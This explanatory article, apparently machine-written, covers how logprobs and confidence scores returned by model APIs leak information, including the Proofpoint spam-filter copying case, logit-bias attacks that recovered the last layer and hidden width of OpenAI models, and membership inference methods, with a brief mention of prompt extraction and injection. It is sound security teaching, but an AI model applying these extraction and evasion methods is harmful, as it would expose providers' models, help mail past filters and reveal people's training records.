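# Information leaks through logits and confidence scores in model APIs (AVID S0301)

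## What a model API returns beyond its answer, and how AVID classifies the leak

A model API (application programming interface) lets a program send an input to a machine-learning model on someone else's computer and receive an answer, such as the label "spam" or a passage of text. Many APIs also return the probability the model gave to its answer, and often the probabilities of the alternatives. Developers can use these numbers to route doubtful cases to a person, compare two models, or find the point in a text where the model was close to guessing. But the numbers also give an outsider information about the model itself, and security researchers treat an API that returns too many of them as a weakness. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue of AI failures, has a category whose name fits this problem, S0301 "Information Leak", under S0300 "Over-permissive API".

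### From an input to a number

Take a spam filter. An email arrives, and the software turns it into numbers, for instance a count of each word. From these the classifier computes a *logit* for each class, meaning a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. Suppose the logits are 4.6 for "spam" and 0 for "legitimate". A function called *softmax* then converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

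p(i) = e^z(i) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(n))

Here z(i) is the logit of class i, and n is the number of classes. For this email, softmax gives probabilities of 0.99 for spam and 0.01 for legitimate. The API returns the label "spam" and may include the 0.99 as a *confidence score*.

A language model does the same thing with far more classes. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes one logit for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Shrink that vocabulary to three and let the input be "The parcel will arrive":

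| Next token | Logit | e^logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow | 5 | 148.4 | 0.844 | −0.17 |
| today | 3 | 20.1 | 0.114 | −2.17 |
| soon | 2 | 7.4 | 0.042 | −3.17 |

The software picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Generating a 200-token reply therefore produces 200 lists of probabilities, and a user who receives only text sees none of them.

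The last column holds the *logprob*, the natural logarithm of the probability. APIs tend to report logprobs because multiplying the token probabilities of a long text gives an inconveniently small number, while logprobs can be added. Some APIs offer *top-k logprobs*, which are logprobs for only the k most likely tokens at each step. At k = 2, the response in the example would include "tomorrow" and "today" but not "soon".

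Logprobs are almost as informative as the logits themselves, because they preserve the differences between logits and lose only their absolute level. The logprobs of "tomorrow" and "today" differ by 2, and so do their logits. The absolute level is lost because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Subtracting 2 from every logit in the table, for example, gives 3, 1 and 0 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

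Some APIs also accept a *logit bias*, a number that the user adds to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. A developer might use a large negative bias to ban a word, or a positive one to push the model towards answering "yes" or "no". The option also weakens the protection that a small k seems to offer. Adding 4 to the logit of "soon" raises its probability to 0.71, which puts it at the top of the list. An API that returns only one logprob per step then returns the one for "soon", which it would otherwise have left out. Since the user knows the size of the bias, they can calculate the original probability of 0.042. Carlini and colleagues used this technique in 2024 to recover the last layer of commercial language models.

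Suppose the spam filter gives a second email logits of 2 and 0, which softmax converts to a 0.88 probability of spam. A user who sees only labels cannot distinguish it from the first email, because both are labeled "spam". A user who sees scores knows that the second is much nearer to the boundary, which is useful to someone trying to get an email past the filter. If deleting one word from the 0.99 email lowers its score to 0.88, the user also learns that the word counted heavily toward the spam label. With labels alone, the result would still be "spam". A two-way label carries at most one bit of information per query, whereas a whole number from 1 to 999 can carry almost ten. Scores can also hint at which records a model was trained on, since models often give unusually confident answers on their training data.

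### What AVID files under S0301

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a US nonprofit, runs AVID. The definition of a vulnerability in AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* covers both flaws that an attacker can exploit and unintended failures, such as demographic bias in a dataset.

AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes the two views of the taxonomy AVID built to sort its records. The "effect" view, for auditors, has three domains (Security, Ethics and Performance), each divided into numbered categories and subcategories. The "lifecycle" view, for developers, follows the stages of a project from L01 (Business Understanding) to L06 (Deployment). S0301 and S0302 ("Excessive Queries") are subcategories of S0300, a category in the Security domain.

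The name "Information Leak" could cover a probability, a chatbot's hidden instructions or a customer's address, and people have applied it broadly. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme that pays researchers for flaws in generative AI, applies S0301 to "prompt extraction", in which a user coaxes a model into revealing the instructions its operator gave it. It also applies S0301 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the model's input. 0DIN's example is a support chatbot that discloses another customer's transaction history to someone posing as an administrator. 0DIN classifies the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, under S0500 (exfiltration) and S0502 (model theft) instead.

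AVID itself uses "leak" just as loosely. Its documentation page *garak* describes how an open-source scanner of that name tests language models. One test, tagged Information Leak and Adversarial Example, checks whether a model will write out the signature of EICAR, a harmless file used to check antivirus software. The "leak" in this test is a string of text, with no probability or score involved.

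MITRE, a US nonprofit whose ATLAS catalogue lists techniques for attacking AI systems, describes the score problem more closely. Its entry *Discover AI Model Outputs* covers outputs, such as class scores, that a system does not need in order to function and that its operators did not mean the end user to have. An attacker may find them in logs or API responses and use them to look for weaknesses. The entry does not fit a provider that documents a logprobs option and sells access to it, because that provider means users to have the numbers. "Over-permissive API" describes that case better, since the question becomes how much a deliberate feature should return.

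The taxonomy also has a smaller role than it once did. AVID used to cover all machine-learning systems, but in 2026 it narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI. Majumdar explained in *What's New in AVID* that this means openly downloadable generative models, closed systems such as ChatGPT and the GPT and Claude APIs, the tools developers build with, and finished applications and agents. The rebuild added 277 reports and made AVID's own taxonomy one of several reference schemes, so security teams can sort the same records by ATLAS technique or severity score. AVID also stopped adding new "vulnerabilities", its term for recurring failure modes, because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. For now, every new submission remains a "report", which documents a single occurrence.

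AVID's new scope covers logprobs from a commercial language model. It generally excludes confidence scores from a spam filter or a medical classifier, although much of the early evidence about score leaks concerns such narrow models. The older records remain, and AVID's *Database* marks those from before 2025 as legacy entries, including the case that best shows what a leaked score can do.

### The Proofpoint case

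In 2019, researchers at the firm Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint's Email Protection, an email filter sold to organisations, left its model's scores in email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide from the reader. The flaw is listed as CVE-2019-20634 in the public list of known software vulnerabilities. The filter was not an API in the usual sense, but it similarly returned a score for an email sent through it.

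According to MITRE, the researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores from the headers. The headers held several scores, so the researchers used simple correlations to find the one that best tracked how safe the filter judged a message to be. They chose "mlxlogscore", which generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer mail. Then they trained a small neural network to predict it from the words in each email, ignoring word order. This gave them a working local copy of the scoring model, which they could query as often as they liked without Proofpoint noticing.

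The copy showed them that "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised the score, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it. They then wrote malicious emails that got favourable scores from the real filter.

An outsider does not normally see the headers on someone else's incoming mail, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the tactic depended on bounces. If an attacker writes to an address that does not exist, the filter may score the message and pass it to the organisation's mail server, which then sends the attacker a failure notice that still contains the scores.

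Proofpoint disputed how much this mattered. It replied that the mlxlogscore was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updates in real time and separately for each recipient, and the company considered that engine immune to this kind of bulk copying. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and the engine in question played no part in detecting viruses or malware. The company rated the severity 3.7 out of 10, or "Low".

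This reply is partly persuasive. If the filter did not block on mlxlogscore, a good mlxlogscore did not guarantee delivery, so the scores alone may not support MITRE's statement that the emails bypassed the live system. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the US government's entry for the flaw, more cautiously describes emails that receive preferable scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". The point about frequent updates is weaker because Proofpoint's advisory gives no measurement of how quickly a copy becomes less useful. The reply does not contradict the most important finding here, that outsiders built a useful copy of a commercial model from numbers it had attached to bounced mail.

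Proofpoint mainly recommended that customers turn on recipient verification, so that mail to nonexistent addresses never reaches the server that would bounce it. Customers could also choose to stop adding the header. Proofpoint wrote that this would not make the product less effective, since customers used the header mainly to see scoring results in other services, but few providers can remove a score with so little effect on their product.

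### Cause and effect

AVID (2023) filed the case under a single security subcategory, S0403, "Adversarial Example", which means an input crafted so that a model misjudges it. The researchers' emails fit that definition, but S0403 covers only the last step of the attack. The record has no S0301 tag for the first step, which was reading a score in a header.

There is a case for filing the leak under evasion, because AVID calls this half of its taxonomy the effect view, and the effect a mail administrator cares about is bad mail getting through. Leaks of this sort also tend to be a means to something else. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reports that attackers steal a model as a step toward evasion, not as an end in itself. Elsewhere, Microsoft lists spam filters, malware classifiers and network anomaly detectors as systems that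 a stolen copy can make easier to evade. If leaks usually lead to evasion, a database that files by outcome will keep putting them in that category.

The outcome points towards the wrong repair. Someone who looks up "Adversarial Example" will think about making the classifier harder to fool, which is difficult. Proofpoint instead fixed the problem with two configuration changes that left the classifier alone. The company's severity rating also treats the case as a leak, since its 3.7 rests on a low loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability. NIST labelled the case "Incorrect Comparison", a software weakness that is hard to connect with scores in a header. MITRE, which maintains the list that label comes from, warns against confusing weaknesses with their impacts, and notes that a loss of confidentiality is an impact that dozens of different weaknesses can produce.

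AVID's tagging format allows several categories on one record, so AVID did not have to choose between S0301 and S0403 for Proofpoint. In AVID's *Schema*, the example record for Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse, has one security category and two ethics categories. More recently, AVID (2026) put both S0301 and S0403 on a report about a data-leakage test of a Liquid AI language model. Both tags would suit Proofpoint too. As the records stand, anyone who counts S0301 records to find out how often scores leak will include tests of chatbot text and miss a mail filter that sent its scores to strangers.

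## Recovering a model's internals from log-probabilities

The researchers who copied Proofpoint's filter trained a network to imitate its scores. Some models are simple enough that an outsider can calculate their parameters exactly without training a network.

### Solving for a small model

Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no questions, multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the resulting logit into a probability. With a single feature x, weight w and bias b, the logit is wx + b. Anyone who sees the probability p can undo the conversion:

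ln(p / (1 − p)) = wx + b

Suppose the API returns 0.731 for x = 0 and 0.953 for x = 1. The formula gives logits of 1 and 3. The first logit is the bias, and the difference between the two is the weight, so two queries recover the model's only parameters, b = 1 and w = 2.

A logistic regression model with d features has d + 1 unknowns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that d + 1 queries at random inputs are almost always enough to solve for them. They extracted two logistic regression models from Amazon's prediction service, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 in 149 seconds. Both copies agreed with the originals on every test input. The larger extraction would have cost about 74 cents at the minimum price Google then set for its own service, $0.50 per thousand queries. The experiment shows that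 Amazon's interface returned enough information to copy a model, but the team had trained the target models in its own accounts, so no customer's model was taken.

Equation solving does not work on decision trees, which sort an input through a series of branching questions. But a tree's confidence score depends on the path the input took, so it works almost as an identifier for that path. Tramèr and colleagues mapped two trees on the service BigML by varying the inputs and watching the score, which took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. Their attacks that used only labels, on other types of model, needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving.

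### The last layer of a language model

This kind of algebra does not work on a whole large language model, which has billions of parameters and applies many nonlinear steps between input and output. Earlier exact attacks on neural networks started at the input and worked upwards, but succeeded only on small networks of a simple type. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started at the output, where the last step is plain multiplication.

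In that step, the model multiplies an internal vector of h numbers by the projection matrix W to get one logit per token. The hidden dimension, h, is much smaller than the vocabulary. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

Take a toy model with five tokens and h = 2. Let the two columns of W be (1, 0, 1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1, −1). If a prompt produces the internal vector (2, 3), the logits are

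2 × (1, 0, 1, 2, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1, 1, −1) = (2, 3, 5, 7, −1)

Two more prompts give two more lists:

| Prompt | Internal vector (hidden) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | (2, 3, 5, 7, −1) |
| B | (1, −1) | (1, −1, 0, 1, 2) |
| C | (3, 2) | (3, 2, 5, 8, 1) |

An outsider sees only the right-hand column, but can see that C is exactly A plus B. However many prompts they try, every new list will be a combination of the first two, so they can conclude that h is 2 without seeing W.

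Real logits contain rounding errors, so C would never equal A plus B exactly, and a strict test would count every list as new. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the independent directions in a set of data. It also gives each direction a singular value, which measures how far the data extend along it. Genuine directions have large singular values, while those created by rounding errors have tiny ones. The attacker sorts the values from largest to smallest and counts how many come before the sharpest drop.

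For five of six open models whose sizes are public, this count was within one of the published size. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a documented hidden dimension of 768, but the count gave 757. The team inspected the model and found that it uses only 757 directions at its normal numerical precision. The others appear at higher precision, but they are very faint. The method measures the width a model uses, which can be slightly less than the width its designers gave it.

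The same decomposition also recovers W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown h-by-h matrix. In the toy case, the outsider could use lists A and B as the two columns of a substitute matrix and represent prompt C by the internal vector (1, 1). Every logit would be correct, but the columns would not be the model's own. More queries cannot completely remove this ambiguity, because a model with different columns and earlier layers changed to match would give identical outputs. For a model with LLaMA 7B's dimensions, the unknown matrix has about 17 million entries, compared with 131 million in W.

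### From five logprobs to a full list

All this requires complete lists of logits, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial model that returned them. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the top five tokens and let users add a logit bias between −100 and 100 to up to 300 tokens. An attacker could combine these two options to recover the logits they needed.

The attacker picks the most likely token as a reference, R, and adds a large bias B to another token, i, to push it into the top five. Biasing a token changes the total in the softmax, and so changes every logprob. But it shifts all the logprobs in one response by the same amount, so the shift cancels when the attacker subtracts one from another. If z stands for an original logit and y for a logprob in the biased response, then

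z(R) − z(i) = y(R) − y(i) + B

For example, if the reference token has a logit of 5, the other token has a logit of −3, and B is 20, the bias raises the other token's logit to 17. The reference token's logprob minus the other token's is then 5 − 17 = −12. Adding B gives 8, the difference between the original logits.

The reference takes one of the five places, so each query reveals four new logits. A full list for a 100,000-token vocabulary takes 25,000 queries, and the attacker needs lists for more than h different prompts. Measuring the width takes far fewer queries than recovering W because it requires logits for only slightly more than h tokens per prompt. To reduce the number of queries further, the team biased one token so strongly that the model kept repeating it, and biased four others just enough to keep them in the top five. Each repetition lengthened the text and so created a new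 prompt, which allowed a single request to return logits for many prompts.

Tighter limits on the output make the attack harder but do not necessarily stop it. Suppose an API returns only the top logprob and allows no bias except −1. In the earlier example of "The parcel will arrive", lowering the logit of "soon" by 1 raises the probability of "tomorrow" from 0.844 to 0.867. From that rise, an attacker can calculate that "soon" had a probability of 0.042, even though "soon" never appears in the response.

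Even without logprobs, an attacker who can set a logit bias can find the smallest bias that makes a given token the most likely one. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris et al., 2023) describes a search for this bias that takes one query per token for each bit of precision. Carlini and colleagues improved on it by testing several tokens at once. Their best version recovered 18 bits of precision at 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 23 bits at 0.25 queries per logit when they could see five logprobs.

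### Results on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, the team attacked five models that the company offered on 1 January 2024:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of measuring it | Cost of recovering W | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not run |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not run |
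| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not run |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were exactly right. It asked the team not to publish the two dimensions for GPT-3.5, and the team deleted the attack data afterwards. The last column shows the error left after choosing the unknown h-by-h matrix that best fits the true weights. In the tests on open models, a randomly initialised matrix gave an error of about 0.02, so the recovered layers are very close to the true ones.

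The evidence for the widths is unusually strong because the models' owner checked the answers. The evidence for full recovery of W covers only ada and babbage. One passage of the paper describes the layer attack as successful on all five models, but according to the notes to its results, the team skipped the other three to protect their weights. The often-repeated $2,000 cost for GPT-3.5 is therefore a projection from the smaller models.

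The logprobs from ada and babbage also revealed that both models use LayerNorm. Most language models rescale the internal vector just before the last layer, by one of two common methods, LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm also centres the vector, which removes one direction. If an attacker subtracts the average logit list from all the others and the measured width falls by one, the model uses LayerNorm. Both ada and babbage showed this drop.

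The last layer of a model like LLaMA 7B holds about 2 per cent of its parameters. The computation before that layer is not linear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of recovering the last layer. However, the hidden dimension gives some indication of a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google had declined to publish for their leading models. Carlini and colleagues left open whether the attack helps a competitor more than training a model on the API's answers.

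### An independent estimate for GPT-3.5

Working independently at the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) at the University of Southern California measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and published the result in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from version 0125 of the model in February 2024. The singular values of the matrix of outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650.

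They nevertheless estimated the hidden dimension at 4,096, for two reasons. Designers traditionally choose powers of two, and 4,096 is 2 to the power 12. Also, errors can only raise the measured dimension, so if about 500 of the outputs were corrupt, a model with 4,096 dimensions would seem to have about 4,600. Corruption was plausible because OpenAI's API did not always return the same numbers for the same query, and the team had to work out which of several slightly different versions each response came from.

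The second reason is sound, and it makes 4,650 a fair upper limit. The first is weaker, because hidden dimensions are not always powers of two. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, and some LLaMA models have 5,120 or 6,656. OpenAI has confirmed the other team's figure for GPT-3.5, but that figure is secret and belongs to different versions of the model, so 4,096 remains a reasonable guess.

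Finlayson and colleagues suggested that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width do. They added that the total could be much higher if the model used a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model runs for each token.

Another result reduces the number of API calls that later attacks need. In the toy model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, the fourth is twice the first plus the second, and the fifth is the first minus the second. An attacker who knows these relations can calculate all five logits from two of them. For a model like GPT-3.5 with 4,096 dimensions, the same method reduces the API calls needed for a full output from 20,000 to about 800. The attacker only has to do the initial mapping once and can share it with others.

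### Reading the number format

Logprobs can also reveal how a model stores its numbers. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) does this with one API call, while the width attacks needed a great many.

Computers can store only certain numbers, which form a grid. In the 32-bit format FP32, neighbouring values near 1 are about 0.0000001 apart. In the 16-bit format BF16, which saves memory and time, they are about 0.008 apart. An API usually reports logprobs in FP32 even if the model computed its logits in BF16. Converting logits to logprobs subtracts the same constant from every logit, so the reported values no longer lie on the BF16 grid, but adding the right constant would move them all back onto it.

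In one of the paper's examples, the first three logprobs are roughly −1.0124, −2.3718 and −2.8288. Adding about 3.1374 to each, at full precision, gives 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.30859375, which are all exact BF16 values. The constant is easy to find because BF16 has only 65,536 possible values. The first logprob leaves at most that many candidates, and each further logprob eliminates those that don't add to it to give a BF16 value. If a candidate works for all 20 logprobs, coincidence is very unlikely. The program tries the coarsest formats first and reports FP32 if none of them fits.

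Zhang and colleagues ran this on 100 prompts per model. The program classified GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as FP32, and GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family as BF16, with at least 97 per cent agreement between prompts. The BF16 results are more convincing, because the program reports FP32 when it finds no grid, and it would do the same if a provider rescaled its BF16 logits in FP32 before the softmax. None of the providers has confirmed the findings, which concern only the logits and not the rest of the model. The researchers regard the leak as minor, and note that the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer return logprobs.

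### Copying behaviour without the weights

The attack on W stops at the last layer because an attacker cannot undo the nonlinear steps before it. Two theoretical papers from 2025 avoid this obstacle by trying to copy the model's behavior instead of its weights.

The first, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), used a much larger table than the one above. Each row is the beginning of a text, each column is a possible continuation plus one further token, and each entry is the logit of that further token. In OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba, all open models, a table with few independent directions (a "low-rank" table) approximates this larger table well. The last layer does not explain this result, though it does explain why single-token logits have few independent directions. The pattern was missing in an untrained copy of OLMo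 and appeared early in training.

The team used the pattern to continue a target prompt by combining the model's logits on unrelated, even nonsensical, prompts. The resulting text was coherent and often related to the target prompt. But to find the right combination, they first had to query the model on the target prompt followed by other continuations.

They also proved that an algorithm can learn a close copy of any model whose table is exactly low-rank, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Real models are only approximately low-rank, and the second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends the proof to such models. Both proofs rely on logits. Learning from sampled text alone is believed to be computationally infeasible in the worst case, even for some models with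 just two independent directions. This is a formal reason to think that scores can reveal far more than text.

Neither result is an attack on a deployed model. The algorithm needs the logits of every token in the vocabulary after any text it chooses, and commercial APIs have offered at most a handful per query. The proof also requires the approximation error to shrink like 1/d^C, where d is the number of directions and C is a sufficiently large constant, but the measured error in OLMo shrank roughly like 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many directions.

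The proven upper bound on the number of queries is also enormous. It grows with the thirteenth power of the text's length, which is already 10^26 for 100 tokens, before counting the vocabulary or the number of directions. An algorithm may need far fewer queries in practice than its proven bound, and Golowich and colleagues did get readable sentences from a simplified version, which they tested on TinyStories-8M, a very small open model that writes children's stories.

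## Inferring training data and hidden prompts from scores

The attacks so far recover information about the model. The same scores can also expose other people's information, such as a record in the model's training data or the hidden prompt the model is answering.

### Why training records score higher

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it gives more probability to the right answer on each training example. A model with many parameters and few examples does this partly by overfitting, which means learning quirks of individual records that don't help with new ones. A classifier might give the correct class a probability of 0.99 on a record from its training data, but only 0.85 if it had never seen that record. *Membership inference* uses this difference. An attacker who already has a record submits it to the model and decides from the scores whether it was in the training data.

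Even when an attacker already has a person's record, correctly guessing that it was in the training set can harm that person by revealing what they have in common with the others in the set. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that learns how cancer patients react to a drug from their body measurements. Someone who has a coworker's measurements cannot tell from them alone whether the coworker has cancer, but can if they learn that the coworker's record was in the training set. Membership in a huge collection of web pages reveals much less about a person, though it may matter in a copyright dispute.

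### Shadow models

An attacker can't infer much from a score of 0.99 without knowing how the model scores records it wasn't trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) solves this with "shadow models", which imitate the target but are trained on data the attacker chose. The attacker queries each shadow model with the records it was trained on and an equal number it wasn't, and labels the resulting scores "in" or "out". The attacker then trains another classifier to tell the two groups of scores apart and applies it to the target's scores.

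The team tested the attack on models they had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, using equal numbers of members and non-members. One Google model, trained on 10,000 purchase records, sorted shoppers into 100 types. The attack found 99 per cent of the members, and its precision, the share of records it labelled as members that were members, was 93.5 per cent. Precision was still 79.5 per cent when the attacker had no real records and knew only how common each purchase was. On a Google model that predicted the main procedure for Texas hospital patients, precision was 65.7 per cent overall, but above 85 per cent for more than 20 of the 100 procedures.

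Overfitting explains much of the variation in leakage. The shopping model was right on 99.9 per cent of its training records but only 66 per cent of new ones. A model that predicted income from census data did almost equally well on both, and the attack on it did no better than chance. But one Amazon model overfitted more than Google's and leaked less, so the type of model matters too.

A simpler attack may also suffice. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) describes a test that classifies a record as training data if the model's error on it is below a threshold. The test's accuracy was close to that of attacks using shadow models.

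### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single threshold ignores how hard each record is to classify. A clear photo of a ship gets a high score whether or not the model trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, showed the effect by running the threshold test on a model that sorts the small photos of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. The test was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but it was good only at recognising non-members. On the 1 per cent of photos that looked most like members, it was right only 48 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

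They argued that researchers should instead fix a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members that an attack wrongly flags, and report how many members the attack finds at that rate. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are in a hospital's training set. An attack that finds half the members with a false-positive rate of 10 per cent has an average accuracy of 70 per cent on a test with equal numbers of members and non-members. In the hospital case, it flags 500 members and 9,900 non-members, so about 95 per cent of the people it flags are not in the training set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would wrongly flag only 99 people.

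Their likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) sets a separate standard for each record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without, and notes the probability p that each one gives to the record's correct class. The attacker then rescales p with the same formula that recovered the logits of a logistic regression:

φ = ln(p / (1 − p))

For any one record, these scaled confidences roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, among the models trained with the record ("in") and another among those trained without it ("out"). The attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each curve, gets φ from the target model, and calculates

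Λ = f(φ; μ_in, σ_in) / f(φ; μ_out, σ_out)

where f is the height of the normal curve at φ. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses "member". Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate.

Suppose the mean is 4 for members and 2 for non-members, both standard deviations are 1, and the target gives 4.5, which is a raw confidence of 0.989. With equal standard deviations, only the exponential part of the normal formula matters:

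Λ = e^(−(4.5 − 4)²/2) / e^(−(4.5 − 2)²/2) = e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125) = e³ ≈ 20

The score is about 20 times more likely if the record was in the training data. For an easier record with means of 5 and 4, the same score of 4.5 would be halfway between them and would give no evidence either way. In the hospital example, where one candidate in 100 is a member, a ratio of 20 raises the chance of membership from 1 per cent to only about 17 per cent.

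With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LiRA found 8.4 per cent of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Shokri and colleagues' method found 0.3 and 1.6 per cent, and the threshold test found none. Most of this difference disappears in average accuracy, which was 63.8 per cent for LiRA on CIFAR-10 and 59.6 per cent for the older method. The attack is practical on models this small, since each shadow model took six minutes to train. Unusual records were the easiest to detect, so people whose data least resembles the rest of the training set are most at risk.

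These numbers may make the attack look more effective than it is. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier evaluations often overstated LiRA because their target models were overconfident on their training data. They also report that the attack's success closely follows the ratio of a model's error on new data to its error on training data. A provider can calculate that ratio without running any attack.

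### Altered scores and bare labels

A provider might hide confidence scores to protect training records. When Shokri and colleagues tested this defence by returning only the label, their attack's accuracy fell from 92 to 66 per cent on shopping records and from 83 to 73 per cent on hospital records, still well above the 50 per cent of random guessing.

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) keeps the scores but makes small, well-chosen changes to them that can fool the attacker's classifier. The provider trains its own membership classifier and, for each query, looks for a change to the scores that makes this classifier give "member" and "non-member" about equal probability without changing the top label. It then applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set limit. The same query always gets the same scores, so an attacker cannot find the true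 ones by repeating it.

The defence reduced every attack tested to chance level, but it changed the scores considerably. On a dataset of places that people had visited, the average distortion was about 0.8, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all the class probabilities. Cutting the top score from 0.9 to 0.5 and spreading the difference over the other classes would give a distortion of 0.8. A user who relies on the scores to decide which cases need a human check would notice a change that large.

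MemGuard also leaves the predicted label unchanged, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an attacker can infer membership from labels alone. The simplest method is to guess "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly. If a model is right on every training record and 60 per cent of new ones, this guess is correct 70 per cent of the time on a test with equal numbers of members and non-members.

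Their better method measures how much a record must change before its label flips. The logistic regression in the previous section had a weight of 2 and a bias of 1, so its label flips where 2x + 1 = 0, at x = −0.5. A record at x = 1 is 1.5 away, and multiplying that distance by the weight gives 3, the record's logit. In this simple model, distance carries the same information as confidence, and an attacker can measure it by trying different inputs and seeing when the label changes. For neural networks the relationship is only approximate. The attacker can start from an input with a different label and move it as close to the record as possible while keeping that label. A cruder method is to add random noise to the record many times and count how often its label stays the same.

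The crude version did about as well as scores on several datasets:

| Training data | Guess "member" if label is right | Scores | Labels under noise | Scores altered by MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 50.0% |
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Places visited | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% | 50.0% |

The percentages are shares of correct guesses. MemGuard has no effect on the two label methods, so the last column overstates its protection. An attacker could ignore the altered scores and do much better. Jia and colleagues tested two attacks adapted to MemGuard, but both relied on the altered scores.

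Withholding scores does increase the number of queries an attack needs. A basic score attack needs one query per record, while the noise method in the table used 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the more careful search for the flipping point matched the score attack with about 2,500 queries, which cost around 25 cents per record at one provider's prices. Even with fewer than 100 queries, an attack using only labels was 4 percentage points more accurate than the simplest guess.

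This comparison has two weaknesses. The target models were small and heavily overfitted, and the team measured average accuracy, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues rejected as a measure. *OSLO* (2024), a later paper on label-only attacks, reports that existing ones struggle to find many members at low false-positive rates. Labels may be nearly as good as scores for guessing membership across many people, but much worse for identifying one person with confidence. Of the defences that Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried, only two consistently reduced both kinds of attack: strong penalties on large parameters, and differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Both made the models less accurate.

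### Membership in a language model's training text

For a language model, the "record" is a passage of text, and the usual tests start from the logprob of each token in it. If the passage is "The parcel will arrive soon", the attacker needs the logprob of "soon", which was −3.17 in the earlier example. An API that scores only the tokens it generates will probably generate "tomorrow" instead and return its logprob, −0.17. The attacker could submit the passage one token at a time and use logit bias to get each next token into the returned results, but a 200-token passage would take at least 200 queries.

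Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared five such tests. The simplest averages the logprobs of the passage's tokens. Three others adjust for how predictable the passage would be even if the model had not trained on it, by comparing its score with a second model's score, its compressed size, or the scores of slightly altered versions. The fifth, Min-k%, averages only the least likely tokens, on the theory that a passage from the training data should contain few tokens with very low probabilities.

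The team tested the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. These models were trained on a public text collection called the Pile, so the team knew which texts were in the training data ("members"). They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. No test exceeded 0.6 on any type of text except GitHub code, where the best reached about 0.7. On the Pile as a whole, the best result against the largest model was 0.558.

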